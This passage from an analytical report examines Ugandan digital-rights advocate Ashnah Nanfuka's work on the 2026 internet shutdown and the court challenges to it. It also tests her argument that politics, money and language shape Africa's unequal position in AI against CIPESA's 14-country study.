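Nanfuka told Allen that the law sets "basic conditions" for a shutdown, including a declared state of emergency. She added that "due process tends to fall away" in a country where the president's son is also the army chief. The son, General Muhoozi Kainerugaba, campaigns for his father's party, although the law bars him from politics.

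The Uganda Law Society made the same argument about the emergency in more detail. Its vice president, Anthony Asiimwe, cited section 87 of the communications law, which lets the UCC suspend services once the president has declared an emergency under article 110 of the constitution. The Independent (2026) reported that he called the order illegal because nobody had declared one. The UCC might reply that its general powers are enough, since it relied on its mandate under the same law to defend the 2021 shutdown. The dispute is about whether a shutdown is lawful only under section 87.

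Nanfuka also criticised the denials. She called the episode "very psychologically informed" and said that the back and forth "undermines faith in all institutions". Allen went further and speculated that confusion and control may have been the main purpose. A simpler possibility is that security officials made the decision and the civil servants who denied it did not know what was coming.

Nanfuka's point about trust holds either way, because the least prepared people were those who believed the officials. The head of Uganda's federation of small and medium-sized businesses told CIPESA that an early warning could have prevented some of the losses.

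### The case in the High Court

Within days of the vote, two lawyers, Michael Aboneka and Raymond Amumpaire, sued the UCC, MTN, Airtel and Lyca Mobile over the 2026 shutdown. Matovu (2026) reported in *Lawyers Challenge Internet Shutdown, Seek Shs100m Compensation and Data Refunds* that they asked for UGX 100 million in compensation and refunds for unused data. Eseaga (2026) reported in *PIN Backs Lawsuit Against Uganda's Telecoms Regulator, MTN and Airtel* that the lawyers sued under Uganda's Human Rights (Enforcement) Act of 2019, with support from Paradigm Initiative, an African digital rights organisation. MTN told Daily Maverick that it had followed the UCC's order in line with its licence obligations. The High Court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

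The lawyers have little reason for optimism based on earlier cases. One judge dismissed a challenge to the 2016 blocks because Unwanted Witness had not provided evidence linking the blocks to the harm it alleged, according to KAA's *Unwanted witness Uganda Vs Attorney General & Uganda Communications Commission*. The Constitutional Court dismissed a separate petition about 2016.

In October 2022, Justice Musa Ssekaana of the High Court of Uganda dismissed *Unwanted Witness (U) Ltd versus Attorney General*, a case about the 2021 internet shutdown. He held that the Constitutional Court had already settled the question, and that a public interest case belonged in that court anyway. He noted that the shutdown had lasted less than two weeks, but he did not test the government's security evidence or decide whether the government needed to declare an emergency.

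Aboneka and Amumpaire say that the shutdown harmed them personally, so they may be better able to answer the objections about evidence and public interest. But Ssekaana treated a ruling about 2016 as settling a dispute about 2021, and another judge could apply the same reasoning to 2026.

Courts elsewhere in Africa have been more willing to rule against governments, often because officials lacked the legal power to act. CIPESA's *Mozambique's Internet Shutdown Case* (2026) describes a July 2026 ruling in which Mozambique's Constitutional Council struck down telecoms rules because parliament had not authorised them. In 2019 Zimbabwe's High Court held that a minister had no authority to order a shutdown. A West African regional court ruled against Togo in 2020 on similar grounds. None of these decisions binds a Ugandan judge, but they suggest that the absence of a state of emergency is a more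 promising argument in court than the economic damage.

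## How does she explain Africa's unequal position in AI?

Nanfuka thinks that politics, money and power explain Africa's unequal position in AI better than technology does. She made this argument in a November 2025 article about four "pillars", or influences, that shape AI on the continent. Part of the argument goes back to a 2022 paper about who gets online and what a country gains when more people do.

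### Internet access and economic growth

Nanfuka wrote *Digital Access and Economic Transformation in Africa* for INET, and INET lists no co-author. She used case studies of several countries to examine how internet access, rights and the economy affect one another.

Her main figures came from the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecoms. In 2019 it estimated that a 10% increase in mobile broadband penetration in Africa would raise GDP per person by 2.5%, and that a 10% price cut would increase adoption by more than 3%. Nanfuka presented the growth figure as confirmed, but it is hard to separate cause from effect because richer countries can also afford more broadband. The price effect is small. If 30% of people in a country have mobile broadband, a 3% increase brings the share to about 31%.

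Nanfuka thought that many African countries were missing out on these gains because of inconsistent policies, over-regulation, weak political will and, in some places, instability. She also wrote that the UN General Assembly had declared internet access a human right in 2016, but the resolution came from the UN Human Rights Council. It condemned governments that deliberately cut people off, but it didn't promise anyone a connection. Nanfuka did recognise that it had no legal force and was mainly about stopping governments from taking access away.

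### The 14-country study behind her article

Nanfuka's *The Four Pillars Shaping The Trajectory of AI in Africa* (2025) takes most of its evidence from CIPESA's *State of Internet Freedom in Africa 2025* (2025). The CIPESA report's credits list five editors and 14 country researchers, but not Nanfuka, so the findings are the work of that team. Nanfuka appears to have arranged them into the four pillars herself.

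The study covers Egypt, Tunisia, Cameroon, Ghana, Nigeria, Senegal, Ethiopia, Kenya, Rwanda, Uganda, Mozambique, Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe. The researchers reviewed literature, compared laws and policies, and interviewed people they had chosen from government, companies, universities, the media and civil society. This method is good for collecting examples, but it cannot show how common a practice is. Some of the sourcing is also weak. For instance, CIPESA reported more than 50 AI disinformation campaigns during municipal elections in Cameroon in 2024, but the source it cited dates from June 2023.

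CIPESA recommended that governments pass comprehensive AI laws, set up independent regulators and require human rights impact assessments for high-risk systems. It also wanted them to ban social scoring, as well as police use of live facial recognition without court oversight. It said technology companies should label AI-generated content and let outsiders audit their most important systems. CIPESA also warned governments against copying laws from other regions. Ainembabazi reports in *Advancing African-Centred AI is a Priority for Development in Africa* that a month later, at a data conference, CIPESA described the European Union's AI Act as a useful model. Governments could adopt the Act's approach of sorting systems by risk without copying its text, but CIPESA did not say which parts would suit African countries.

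Nanfuka gave the most weight to politics when she announced the report, writing twice in a short article that the political environment is "a crucial determinant of AI's trajectory".

### Democracies and authoritarian states

Nanfuka argued that democracies have shown they can use AI to improve government and make it more accessible, while authoritarian states may use it to tighten their control. She named South Africa, Ghana, Namibia and Senegal as democracies, and Cameroon, Egypt, Ethiopia and Rwanda as more authoritarian.

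Nanfuka's South African example is Lwazi, an AI assistant that the revenue service uses in tax assessments. She wrote that it makes the process more efficient and reduces corruption. CIPESA mentioned only efficiency. It also reported that the service does 75% of assessments with AI products, a figure from a blog post by Microsoft, which sells such products. Nanfuka's Ghanaian examples are Khaya, a translator for local languages, and DeafCanTalk, an app that translates between sign language and speech.

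She contrasted these with Rwanda, where government supporters used large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to write propaganda. At least 464 accounts posted about 650,000 messages on X, according to the CIPESA report, which relied on the newsletter *Africa Confidential*. The messages imitated ordinary people's support for the government and crowded out its critics. Critics can still post, unlike in an internet shutdown, but their posts are harder to find.

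The contrast between democracies and authoritarian governments is less clear than Nanfuka made it, because she compared helpful uses of AI in the former with harmful ones in the latter. CIPESA also found helpful uses under authoritarian governments. Uganda's tax authority uses AI to detect fraud, and chatbots in Ethiopia's telecoms sector have cut customer response times by 60%. Among the harmful uses it found in democracies were "smart city" surveillance systems in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa.

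Freedom is also a poor guide to how well prepared a government is to use AI. The CIPESA report includes scores out of 100 for all eight countries from Freedom House, the International Telecommunication Union and the consultancy Oxford Insights:

| Country | Political freedom (2025) | Digital development (2025) | Government AI readiness (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 81 | 85.0 | 52.9 |
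| Ghana | 80 | 70.6 | 43.3 |
| Namibia | 73 | 73.2 | 33.3 |
| Senegal | 69 | 71.6 | 46.1 |
| Rwanda | 21 | 51.9 | 51.3 |
| Egypt | 18 | 77.9 | 55.6 |
| Ethiopia | 18 | 44.0 | 38.3 |
| Cameroon | 15 | 46.3 | 33.5 |

The four democracies average 43.9 for AI readiness, and the four authoritarian states average 44.7. Egypt has the highest score of the 14 countries in the study, and Rwanda has the third highest. Rwanda was among the first African countries to adopt a national AI policy, in 2023.

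Nanfuka was mostly writing about what governments do with AI, while the readiness index measures whether they are equipped to use it, so this does not refute her. A well-prepared authoritarian state might be more worrying than a badly prepared one. But this does mean that democracy cannot explain which countries are ahead. CIPESA was more careful about Rwanda than Nanfuka was, grouping it with Kenya, Nigeria and Tunisia as countries with "mixed prospects", where AI is growing but the government's record on rights could hold it back.

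Nanfuka's Kenyan example is also awkward, because a useful local tool is weak evidence of how free people are to criticise the national government. She praised Sauti ya Bajeti ("Voice of the Budget"), a tool run by the government of one county, Machakos, that lets people ask questions about public spending. But Kenya had the largest fall in internet freedom of the 72 countries in Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025*, which covers June 2024 to May 2025.

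### Computing power and money

Nanfuka argued that countries with better infrastructure, higher incomes and more people online are more likely to shape AI, and named South Africa, Tunisia and Egypt among them. Other countries risk falling behind or depending on systems that foreign companies designed for use elsewhere. She called the result a "two-tier continent".

Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but only about 1% of its computing capacity, which makes it hard to train, adapt or test AI models locally. The 1% figure is rough, since CIPESA took it from a commentary rather than making its own count, but the gap in investment is clearly very large. In July 2025, the African company Cassava Technologies announced a $720 million investment in computing power across five countries. The American Stargate project, announced by OpenAI the same year, was to cost $500 billion, almost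 700 times as much.

Nanfuka listed several other investments:

- a $1 billion data centre project in Kenya by Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates
- a 44-megawatt data centre in Kenya, which Airtel expects to complete in 2027
- $297 million from Microsoft for cloud computing and AI
- $17.5 million from the Gates Foundation for an AI centre in Rwanda

Her wording implies that Microsoft's $297 million was for Kenya, but according to CIPESA's report it was for South Africa. She also noted that most of the continent depends on outside funding to build AI infrastructure. She did not discuss who would control the new capacity. A data centre in Nairobi could make computing faster and cheaper for Kenyan developers, but its foreign owners would still decide what to charge and whom to serve.

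Wealth and infrastructure explain more than democracy does about which countries are ahead in AI, but not everything. Rwanda's GDP per person is about $1,040, and only 34% of its people are online. Namibia's figures are $4,660 and 64%, yet it scores 18 points lower for AI readiness. CIPESA attributed low scores like Namibia's to governments giving AI less priority. Nanfuka's four pillars do not include government ambition, though they probably should. Ambition has limits, because a government with little money can write a strategy but still needs computers to train a model.

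### Who writes the rules?

Nanfuka also argued that AI governance favours the state. Governments often draw up AI policies in private, exclude civil society and the media, and put economic growth ahead of rights. She noted that none of the 14 countries had a comprehensive AI law. Most had strategies or were drafting them, but a strategy usually gives people no legal way to challenge a government that ignores it.

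None of the 14 appears to have passed such a law by early December 2026. Kenya's parliament has considered one, the Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026. A Senate committee rejected it in October over concerns that harsh penalties and compliance rules could hold back local innovation (Ngugi, 2026, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*). The committee wanted a national policy first (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*). In July, *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (THISDAYLIVE, 2026) reported that a broader Nigerian law on the digital economy was weeks away, but there is no sign that it has passed. Zimbabwe adopted an AI strategy for 2026 to 2030, which is not a law.

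In *CIPESA Weighs in on Kenya's Draft Guidance Notes on AI*, Kambua writes that Kenya's bill proposed a public register of high-risk AI models and included rules on synthetic political content. The delay matters because Kenya holds a general election in 2027.

Other laws can give people some protection where there is no AI law. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that Worldcoin, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, had broken the country's data protection law. Worldcoin had scanned the irises of hundreds of thousands of Kenyans without valid consent or a proper assessment of the risks. Nanfuka was right that older laws leave gaps, since a privacy law does little to settle who is liable when an AI system makes a mistake. But Mozambique and Namibia had no data protection law when CIPESA did its study, and for them passing one may be more urgent than passing an AI law.

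The remedy Nanfuka passed on from CIPESA could worsen the problem she diagnosed, because a state that already has too much power over AI could write a law that gives it more. Uganda's government has used its computer misuse law against critics, and it could use an AI law with a vague ban on "harmful" content in the same way. CIPESA recommends making regulators independent and involving more people in drafting. Kambua also reported CIPESA's warning that regulation is incomplete if it covers companies but leaves out government and security agencies. The advice is sensible, but governments that use laws against their critics are the least likely to follow it.

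Paul Kimumwe, also writing for CIPESA, pointed out that Kenya had costed its AI strategy at 152 billion shillings over five years, but he found no dedicated funding for it in the 2026/27 budget.

### Deepfakes and missing languages

Nanfuka also argues that AI itself makes inequality worse. Her examples include deepfakes (realistic fake videos, images or recordings of people) and AI systems that work badly in African languages. She acknowledges that these problems occur in every country, however democratic, which makes politics look less decisive than she suggests elsewhere.

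Nanfuka wrote that AI-driven campaigns in Namibia and South Africa "are believed to have influenced perceptions of legitimacy and outcome". She did not say who believes this, and the evidence in CIPESA's report is weaker than her wording implies. The report showed that fakes circulated but did not measure whether they changed anyone's mind. In South Africa in 2024, people shared a deepfake of Donald Trump endorsing the MK Party and a fake video of Joe Biden threatening sanctions if the African National Congress won. In Namibia that November, one fake video showed Biden supporting Netumbo Nandi-Ndaitwah, the ruling party's candidate, and another appeared to show her collapsing. If these two videos had any effect, they would have pushed voters in opposite directions.

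Nanfuka cited the "2024 elections and protests in Kenya" as well. The protests took place in 2024, but the election was in 2022.

Politics may still affect who produces the fakes. In Rwanda, a large network promoted the people already in power. In Namibia, some fakes helped the ruling party and others attacked it. But a few examples from each country are not enough to establish a pattern.

She had better evidence on language. She wrote that AI systems include only "a handful" of Africa's languages and that platforms design their moderation around Western norms. She called the result "algorithmic second-class citizenship". CIPESA cited 2022 research that found more than 90% of Africans have to switch to a second language to use major platforms. The consequences can be deadly. During the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, Facebook's Nairobi hub had too few moderators who spoke Tigrinya or Amharic,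 and its systems failed to detect genocidal posts.

"A handful" slightly understates the number of African languages covered. Projects by Mozilla and Meta have included at least 32, and local developers have built tools such as Khaya and TUNBERT, a model for Tunisian Arabic. But Africa has perhaps 2,000 languages, and a company that can translate a language may still moderate content in it badly.

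This pillar differs from the others because it mixes causes with results. Foreign developers' neglect of African languages helps explain why Africans get less from AI than Americans do, but not why South Africa is ahead of Cameroon. Deepfakes explain neither gap, although they may do more damage in countries where fewer people know how to check whether a video is real.

### Is it too soon to focus on AI?

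Jimmy Kainja, a senior lecturer at the University of Malawi, thinks digital rights groups tend to move on before solving older problems, which he called "thematic displacement" in a 2025 commentary on CIPESA's website. He had attended six editions of FIFAfrica and contributed to several of CIPESA's yearly reports, so he was partly criticising a movement he belongs to. He asked whether people can meaningfully discuss biased algorithms in countries where journalists risk arrest for what they post and many citizens cannot afford reliable internet.

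He wanted campaigners to ask how AI continues older struggles over surveillance, censorship and access, rather than ignore it. Some participants at the 2025 forum similarly warned that without connectivity and digital literacy, countries could pursue data centres and other projects they cannot sustain, according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on Internet Governance, Platform Accountability, and AI at FIFAfrica 2025*.

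Nanfuka's pillars largely answer this objection. She began with political freedom and internet access, the problems that worried Kainja, and argued that existing inequalities shape AI. Two months after the article on AI, she was still writing about the older issues, this time Uganda's election shutdown.

Nanfuka's weakness is that she did not rank CIPESA's recommendations, which include cheaper internet access alongside AI regulators, impact assessments and new laws. The order matters when governments and campaigners have little money. Only about a quarter of people in sub-Saharan Africa use the internet, according to CIPESA. A chatbot that answers questions about the budget is little use to the rest, or to anyone during an internet shutdown. Going by Kainja's argument, affordable access and protection from arrest should usually come before a specialised AI law. Rules on police facial recognition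 are an exception, because a camera can identify people who have never been online.

### The AI risks she writes about

Nanfuka's writing on AI covers propaganda, surveillance, public services, investment, language and regulation. She attributes the danger to governments and propagandists who misuse AI, or to companies that build it without thinking about Africans. Her interest in AI has grown quickly since 2023, when she mentioned it only in passing in an article on disinformation.

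Nanfuka does not discuss the possibility of people losing control of advanced AI systems. CIPESA's report touches on the risks of advanced AI when it mentions that Kenya joined an international network of AI safety institutes and that Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023. She left both facts out of her articles about the study.
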